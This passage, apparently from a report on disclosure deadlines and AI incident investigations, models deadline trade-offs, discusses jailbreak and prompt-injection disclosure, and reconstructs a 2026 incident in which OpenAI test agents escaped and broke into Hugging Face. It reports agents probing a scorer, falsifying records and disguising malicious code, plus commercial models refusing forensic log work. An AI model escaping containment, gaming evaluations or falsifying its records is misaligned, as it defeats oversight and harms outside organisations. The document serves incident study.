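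The table leaves out what happens if the deadline passes before the supplier has finished. To include that, count the days on which an outsider knows about an unfixed flaw. If the supplier finishes on day F and nobody publishes earlier, the expected number is

F − (1 − e^(−λF)) ÷ λ.

At a rate of 1 in 300, the exposure is 12.2 days if the supplier finishes on day 90 and 1.5 days if it finishes on day 30. A shorter deadline therefore reduces exposure by almost 11 days if it makes the supplier finish on day 30. But if the finder publishes on day 30 and the supplier still needs until day 90, the exposure is 61.5 days, and the flaw is public for 60 of them.

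If every supplier would otherwise take 90 days to fix a flaw, about 82% of them have to meet a 30-day deadline for it to do more good than harm, assuming the late ones still finish on day 90. If the late ones finish on day 45, 28% is enough. If others find flaws ten times as fast, 16% is enough even when the late ones take until day 90.

The model counts a day when one stranger knows about the flaw as equally bad as a day when everyone does, which makes short deadlines look better than they are. It also leaves out a benefit of publication, which is that customers who know about the flaw can switch the product off. This omission makes short deadlines look worse than they are. Even so, the model shows where the two sides differ. Supporters of a 30-day deadline believe that other people will soon find the same flaw and that most suppliers will speed up, while opponents doubt at least one of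 these claims.

### Who could meet 30 days

Project Zero's list gives some idea of how quickly suppliers fix flaws. The table counts only the 2026 reports old enough on 3 November for the outcome to be known, so a flaw reported in late October, for example, doesn't count as a failure to meet 30 days.

| Limit | Reports at least that old | Fixed within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 46 | 37 (80%) |
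| 60 days | 74 | 32 (43%) |
| 30 days | 84 | 18 (21%) |

About four in five of the suppliers' repairs would have missed the 2028 deadline. But these suppliers had 90 days, so they had little reason to finish in 30, and the dates suggest that they held many fixes for a scheduled release. Apple fixed eight of the flaws on 26 October, and Samsung's mobile division fixed five on 6 October. On 25 August Project Zero reported fourteen flaws in Apple's image software. Apple fixed two of them in 20 days and two more in 62, and had not fixed the other ten after 70. Since Apple released some fixes in 20 days, it could probably have released more that quickly, but not necessarily all fourteen.

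Volunteers fixed flaws faster than most companies. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that volunteer-maintained projects had fixed every bug the team reported in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. The list is broadly consistent with this. For example, the maintainers of FreeType, a widely used program for drawing fonts, fixed four flaws in four days or fewer each.

Anthropic's results are much less encouraging. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as the company knew, patched 629, about one in eight of those reported. Many of the reports were recent, and 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, so some may be false alarms. But volume probably explains much of the difference. A volunteer who gets one well-documented report a year from Project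 Zero can set other work aside to fix it, but can't do that for seven or eight, and other companies are sending reports too. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, fears that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

Anthropic tries to limit the burden on maintainers by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending large numbers of reports, and by including a candidate patch when it has one. This probably helps maintainers more than an extra 15 days would.

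Vendors also told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix its bugs ahead of more serious ones from other finders, or stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero responded by introducing the change in stages. That gives vendors time to improve, but they still have an incentive to fix bugs from the finder with the strictest deadline first.

A hurried repair may also fail. Microsoft's first attempt to repair EchoLeak didn't work, as testers found the following month. With AI systems, replaying the attacks is quick because a program can run 1,500 replays overnight. Finding out whether the repair spoils ordinary work takes longer. The hospital needs several days of real mail to notice, for example, that the assistant has stopped answering patients who write in Turkish.

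Customers have a related problem with *change control*, the procedure for testing and approving a change before using it. A hospital has good reasons not to use new software with patients the day it comes out. But Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that organisations that patch monthly are now slower than disclosure. The hospital can handle permissions separately, because removing the assistant's access needs little testing. Its staff can do that on the day of an advisory and take two weeks to test and approve the new version.

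### Should severity set the deadline?

Google's Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a deadline. It reasons that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. Anthropic gives vendors 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the two companies announced these opposite positions within a week of each other.

Project Zero's premise is roughly right, though attackers presumably search hardest where the rewards are greatest. Its conclusion also holds in the model above. If a flaw is ten times as harmful, exposure is ten times as harmful both before and after the deadline, so the share of suppliers that must meet the deadline doesn't change. Severity matters because engineers' time is limited, which the model leaves out. A supplier with twenty reports and enough staff to repair eight this month has to choose which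 to repair, and a single deadline for all twenty doesn't help it choose.

What each team reports helps explain the disagreement. Project Zero files only flaws with "substantial severity", so a second deadline would add little except arguments about ratings. It already calls its negotiations with vendors "unmanageable", now that it finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic's public list includes flaws it rates low, and treating those like flaws that allow a complete takeover of a server would waste maintainers' time.

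Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when they disagree about a flaw's severity, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by calling a high-severity flaw medium. Few will bother for so little time, and the 7-day deadline applies whatever the rating if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. But if a customer's contract gives the supplier 7 or 90 days to fix a flaw depending on its rating, the customer should be able to challenge the rating.

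### Deadlines set by governments

Government deadlines mostly limit how long customers take to install a fix rather than how long suppliers take to write one. The US directive of June 2026, for example, gives federal agencies three days to repair the most dangerous flaws in their own systems. CISA also lets agencies defer lower-risk work, which matters because they could not meet a three-day limit for every flaw. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the deadlines.

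CISA justified the change partly by AI's effect on the number of known vulnerabilities and the speed of attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive binds only agencies, though CISA "strongly encourages" others to do something similar. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but that deadline doesn't apply to fixing them.

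India's 12-hour limit is even shorter. A hospital could withdraw a permission or disconnect a product in that time, but it could hardly test and install a new version. Very short limits are sensible for mitigation, but a rule that applies them to repairs as well will push people to install untested fixes, which is reckless.

For a hosted assistant, neither kind of rule binds the party that can make the repair. A law that gives the hospital three days doesn't bind the laboratory, so the hospital's contract with the software company has to cover the repair.

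### Flaws in model behaviour

The November policies were written for ordinary software. Anthropic's covers vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source programs, and its bounty programme directs jailbreak reports to a separate address. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that jailbreaks should get the same treatment as other security flaws, because researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report them to AI companies.

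The chance that someone else will find the same flaw justifies short deadlines at least as well for AI as for software. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a test of an automated system that looks for ways past the filters guarding its models against biological weapons work. The company compared the system's results with the best submissions to its bounty programmes on 8 questions and 3 generations of filters. The system beat the human finders in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched them in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months. Anthropic was judging its own system, and a jailbreak of equal quality isn't necessarily the same jailbreak. But if a machine can find an equally good one in two days, keeping a particular one secret for 90 days provides very little protection.

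Publishing a flaw in an AI model, however, does less good than publishing one in ordinary software. When Project Zero publishes a flaw in a web server, administrators can turn off the vulnerable feature. When somebody publishes the exact text that gets a model to help with a weapon, only the laboratory can do anything about it, and anyone else can use the text. The hospital's prompt injection falls between these cases, because customers can act on a warning by withdrawing permissions and don't need the attacker's exact wording to do so.

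A deadline also assumes that there will be a fix. Jailbreaks and prompt injections seldom have one, and a supplier can claim a fix after any small improvement. Full X avoids arguments over whether a bug is fixed, because Project Zero publishes on the planned day and describes how users are protected. Finders of flaws in model behaviour could also publish on the deadline, giving the kind of flaw, the affected versions, the attack's success rate before and after the repair, and what customers can do. They would withhold the working attack text when it would help someone cause serious harm and customers could not use it to defend themselves.

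Several laboratories' models may share the same flaw. For software, Anthropic's policy is to try to warn every affected project before publishing a vulnerability pattern that many of them share. Likewise, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' chatbots should report it to all four on the same day and give them the same deadline.

### A defensible set of times

The following times are for a supplier of a hosted AI product. They run from when the report arrives, except in the last row. "Severe" means that a stranger could obtain a customer's data or act in the customer's name.

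| | Attackers are using it | Severe, no known attacks | Less severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge | 4 hours, by telephone | 1 working day | 3 working days |
| Mitigate by any means, including switching a feature off | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
| Repair permissions or application code | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Improve a filter or system prompt, with tests on ordinary use | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
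| Retrain or replace the model | No fixed date; publish a measured success rate every 90 days | The same | Next planned version |
| Finder publishes | 7 days | 30 days, or 44 if the supplier is making progress | 90 days |
| Customer installs a new version or leaves a pinned one | 3 days | 14 days | 30 days |

Mitigation has the shortest deadline because a supplier can start it without diagnosing the flaw. A supplier that can't mitigate a flaw within 24 hours probably never built an off switch, and it should build one before selling the product to a hospital.

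Thirty days for a severe flaw in a hosted product is strict but realistic. The supplier doesn't have to wait for customers to install anything, and OpenAI repaired several serious flaws in its agents within two weeks. The 14-day extension comes from Anthropic's policy and keeps a supplier from releasing a bad repair on day 29. The same deadlines apply to software that customers install, along with the last row of the table. For that software, the finder could describe the flaw when the patch comes out, since attackers can study the patch anyway, but hold back ready-made attack code for another 14 days.

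Suppliers get 90 days to fix less severe flaws because they already meet that deadline for about four in five of Project Zero's reports, and because the extra time lets them fix the severe ones first. If good measurements show that the daily chance of someone else finding the same flaw is closer to 1 in 30 than 1 in 300, 90 days will be too long even for less severe flaws.

Retraining has no deadline because nobody can promise that it will fix the flaw. A laboratory that had to retrain within 30 days would either miss the deadline or release a model that its customers haven't tested. The laboratory can promise to measure how often the attack succeeds, and publishing that rate lets the hospital judge whether the assistant should regain access to its mailbox.

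## Working with safety investigations

A *safety investigation* is an inquiry into why an AI system behaved as it did and what would prevent a repeat. By Friday the hospital's assistant can do less harm, but nobody has explained why it obeyed a stranger's email, or why the laboratory took until Wednesday to notice that it had weakened its own filter on Sunday. Safety investigations often run alongside three other inquiries that rely on the same logs and interviews with the same staff.

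| Inquiry | What it asks in the hospital's case | Speed | Secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic response | Which records left, and can the attacker still get in? | Hours to days | Affected parties need the details at once; the attacker should not get them |
| Legal inquiry | Did anyone break the law, and who owes the patients compensation? | Months to years | Each side guards its lawyers' advice, and the police may want silence |
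| Supplier's own review | Why did the software company sell a product that never checked the recipient? | Weeks | The company decides what to publish |
| Safety investigation | Why did the model obey, and what would stop it next time? | Weeks to months | Witnesses talk in private; the findings come out |

An investigator and a court can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. The investigator may find that the attack succeeded because of the weakened filter, while the court holds the hospital liable for giving an appointment assistant access to full patient records.

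Legal and safety inquiries can conflict. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit wants staff to write down as little as possible, but a safety investigator needs them to describe their mistakes in detail. Staff are unlikely to do that if they expect their words to be used in a claim for damages.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. All four inquiries followed this incident. The dates below come mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

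| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes the break-in without knowing whose agents did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
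| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and the outside investigators publish theirs |

In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It said it did not know which model the attacker had used and had not finished checking whether the break-in affected customers' data. It had closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised machines and hired outside forensic specialists. It had also already reported the break-in to law enforcement when it published the disclosure, four days before anyone knew that the intruder belonged to a company Hugging Face would soon be working with.

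OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They had no reason yet to suspect a connection to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) takes this sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and points out that OpenAI learnt it was responsible through a routine request to revoke credentials.

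Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but not who it was, while OpenAI could see its own agents but had not traced everything they did outside its systems. Hugging Face's early publication probably helped, because it gave OpenAI a public account to compare with its own findings. It also left OpenAI with little to gain from waiting, which may explain why OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day but took 29 days to tell Services Australia.

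The two companies then worked on a joint reconstruction, with OpenAI contributing to Hugging Face's timeline. The timeline covers the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover from its logs, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face first used commercial language models to read the logs, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

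SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up because it could not tell the test code that the agents had left behind from real hiding tools. OpenAI could have identified some of that code if it had known sooner. OpenAI had also reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but it found another copy on 29 July.

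### What changed after the first accounts

OpenAI (2026) at first named GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, and "an even more capable pre-release model", which readers could reasonably take for a product about to go on sale. A week later it explained that this was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Reuters had reported that the agents also got into the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Hugging Face amended its timeline to make clear that Modal's platform was intact and that the agents had used an unprotected application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Breached.company, a small news site, corrected its early story of a single agent at work over one weekend. The outside investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

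The correction about motive matters most for prevention. Both companies first wrote that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI largely accepts this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had been after them, but agents stuck on impossible tasks need a way to stop and report that a task is broken. A forensic response would not have uncovered the motive, because it focuses on what the intruder took.

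The accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face, the outside investigators and JFrog, a software vendor, are not fully independent, although Breached.company describes them as four independent accounts that corroborate each other. OpenAI helped with Hugging Face's timeline, the investigators worked from OpenAI's data, and their findings informed OpenAI's report. Because of these shared sources, the accounts could contain the same mistake.

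### The warnings OpenAI had

According to OpenAI's August report, one of its teams had seen the message board in late May, and the company had another warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the alarm to the same kind of hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. In early July, the agents crashed an internal service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

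OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it admits a mistake by writing "should have" instead of "could have".

The company is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff understood the alarm and let the run continue. But if somebody rated an alarm one grade lower, the person on call would still decide whether to pause. Software that ends a test when nobody answers the page is still in development.

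### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what its agents had done, and it let METR and Redwood Research examine why the agents had done it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the investigators' at 91.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

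| What they had | What they did not have |
| --- | --- |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with the raw reasoning | The model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had also locked away from its own researchers |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; they had to request data |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's report, before it came out |
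| Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, worth about $400,000, but no fee | The exact times of individual actions, which they had to reconstruct |

OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. Under the definition at the start of this section, the investigators could therefore study part of the "why" but not what would prevent a repeat.

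The agreed dates excluded the agents' break-in at Services Australia, which took place a week before the period began. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in shortly before the investigators' last visit. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the dates to hide it. The company said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal services. But investigators who controlled their own scope could have widened it in August.

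For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators criticised this selection in a draft. OpenAI then gave them a much fuller set, and they ended up with a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Until the third visit, they mistook an agent's name, which kept appearing in the messages, for the name of a project phase. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. These falsifications were all small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more thorough tampering.

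Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They report that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines would have avoided this conflict of interest without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, though its analysis might have been worse.

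OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the report, apart from the investigators' description of their scope and terms. It let them quote 30 passages of model reasoning verbatim, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. To their credit, they also disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected their judgement calls while drafting, which shows that a supplier can influence a report without deleting anything from it.

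### Invited by the supplier, or independent of it

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air accidents in the United States. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

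| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI had to agree to it | The board, by law |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates; the parties agreed on the questions | The board |
| How it gets evidence | By asking | It can compel people to hand it over |
| Who can remove text | OpenAI | The board, though companies can object to the release of trade secrets |
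| Use in lawsuits | No special protection | Courts may not admit its conclusions in suits for damages |
| Time to a full report | 44 days after the attack ended | Often one to two years |

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. The airline and the manufacturer send engineers to help as *parties* because their engineers know the aircraft best, but the companies may not send lawyers or insurers in that role. A similar board for AI would need suppliers' engineers just as much.

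Investigating at the supplier's invitation had advantages. It needed no new law, produced a substantial report within weeks, and gave investigators raw reasoning that the company normally keeps secret. A board that takes 18 months would often report on a model that nobody could run any more. It would also have more cases than it could handle, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to notify.

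But an invitation system covers only companies willing to invite investigators, and the worst case may involve one that isn't. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The LessWrong commenter would make submission compulsory above a certain severity, which seems right. A good threshold would be an AI system getting into an outside organisation's computers without permission or seriously injuring someone, because both can be established before anyone knows the cause.

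Suppliers could keep inviting investigators for everything below the threshold, but on better terms. The investigators would choose the date range and could widen it. The supplier could ask for deletions only for reasons listed beforehand, such as a security risk, and an outsider accepted by both sides would settle disputes.

AI safety institutes have relevant experience but could face conflicts of interest when investigating incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test OpenAI's models and know its staff. But they mostly work by agreement with the companies, and an institute that tested a model before its release would be judging its own work if the model later did harm. The United States made its accident board fully independent of the transport department in 1975 to avoid that kind of conflict. An institute can also be too close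 to an incident, and Wijk and colleagues cite the UK institute's published report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing as an example.

Security professionals can also review each other's incidents. On 28 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a first post-mortem with help from more than 50 security leaders and a first-hand account by Hugging Face's responders, according to its *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026). The post-mortem reached other companies a month before the full reports, but it could include only what the two companies were ready to disclose.

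Australia used two political processes, a government review and a parliamentary inquiry. Documents tabled in parliament exposed the government's own delay, which no investigation commissioned by OpenAI would have examined. Neither the review nor the inquiry could explain why the agent broke in, because that evidence is in OpenAI's logs.

### Protecting what witnesses say

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why its on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. They may have been following a rule or seen similar alarms every week. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the company's report contains almost no verbatim model reasoning and no reasoning by employees. The blog post accompanying the report does quote the models. The employees' reasoning would be more useful to other companies than the models', because those companies have on-call staff of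 their own.

Employees will explain such a decision only if they can do so safely. Air-accident investigators can offer considerable protection because the rules restrict the release of witness statements. Parliamentary privilege generally stops courts from using evidence against the witness who gave it to an inquiry, which may have made it easier for OpenAI's Jason Kwon to concede in Sydney that the company should have told people sooner. An investigator invited by a supplier can offer neither protection. The supplier can promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they describe, and the investigator can leave out names, but a court can still order both to hand over interview notes. Witnesses should know this before they start talking. The supplier's promise should not cover people who destroy evidence or lie.

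### What customers owe, and what they can expect

A customer should give investigators the facts that only it has, including the embarrassing ones, even when it is angry with the supplier. The hospital has to hand over the original email and the list of permissions it gave the assistant, let its clerks and IT staff give interviews, and keep the investigators' drafts confidential. When Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for the details of the attack, he also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for defence, ITPro reported. The request for details serves a safety investigation, while the request for computing power is about redress. A customer that holds back its logs until the supplier pays will delay the repair for everyone.

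In return, a customer can expect to hear what the investigation covers and what it leaves out. Hugging Face suffered the damage but was not a party to the agreement that set METR's seven questions, none of which was about the extent of the break-in. A harmed customer should be able to add questions and correct facts about itself before publication, and it should receive urgent findings at once. If the supplier's safety filters block the customer's own forensic work, the supplier should lift them for named people. OpenAI did so for METR and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models.

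Customers can also ask how investigators protect the data they collect. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and systematically probed its public systems in May. It regards both as near misses and has increased its spending on security. Here too, the hospital can limit its risk by sending investigators invented patient records.

### When duties collide

Suppose the hospital, the software company and the laboratory agree on a safety investigation and choose a university researcher who works for none of them to conduct it. Each may add questions but may not remove any. In the first weeks, she faces four conflicts.

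On Wednesday the police ask the hospital to keep the outside address secret because they are watching the mailbox. The hospital can agree, and the software company can still search every customer's logs for the address and phone those affected without making the address public. When the police also ask the hospital to delay its letters to the 43 patients, the hospital should ask for a written request with an end date. The European guidelines on data breaches allow such a delay if early disclosure would harm an investigation, but the hospital must still report to the data-protection authority on time. On Friday one patient finds her diagnosis on a website, where the attacker has published the data. Further delay would protect only the attacker, so the letters should go out that day.

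The software company's lawyer wants the security firm to report to her, so that its findings stay confidential if patients sue. OpenAI's report similarly describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". This arrangement is legitimate, but it does not reliably keep findings confidential. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. The company should keep two documents. Its engineers write a plain chronology of events, which goes to the hospital, the researcher and the authority. The lawyer's assessment of who is liable stays with her.

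*Other customers have a right to confidentiality.* The researcher wants to compare the two leaks, but the second contains the records of 61 of the hospital group's patients. The software company is only the group's data processor and cannot share the records without the group's permission. It asks for permission and meanwhile sends her the attacker's email and the assistant's actions with the patients' details replaced.

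A clerk remembers that on Monday morning she saw an odd, empty reply to a second unknown address and closed it without telling anyone. She would have good reason to keep quiet if the hospital's managers could use this against her, but the hospital has promised in writing that they won't, so she mentions it. The software company searches for the address and finds that the attacker first tried the method on Sunday night, a few hours after the laboratory changed its filter.

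The researcher sends all three parties her draft and gives them a week to correct factual errors. The laboratory asks her to delete the score at which its filter blocks an email, and she does, because an attacker could use it. She refuses its other request, to delete a sentence saying that it released the change to the filter without running its usual tests.
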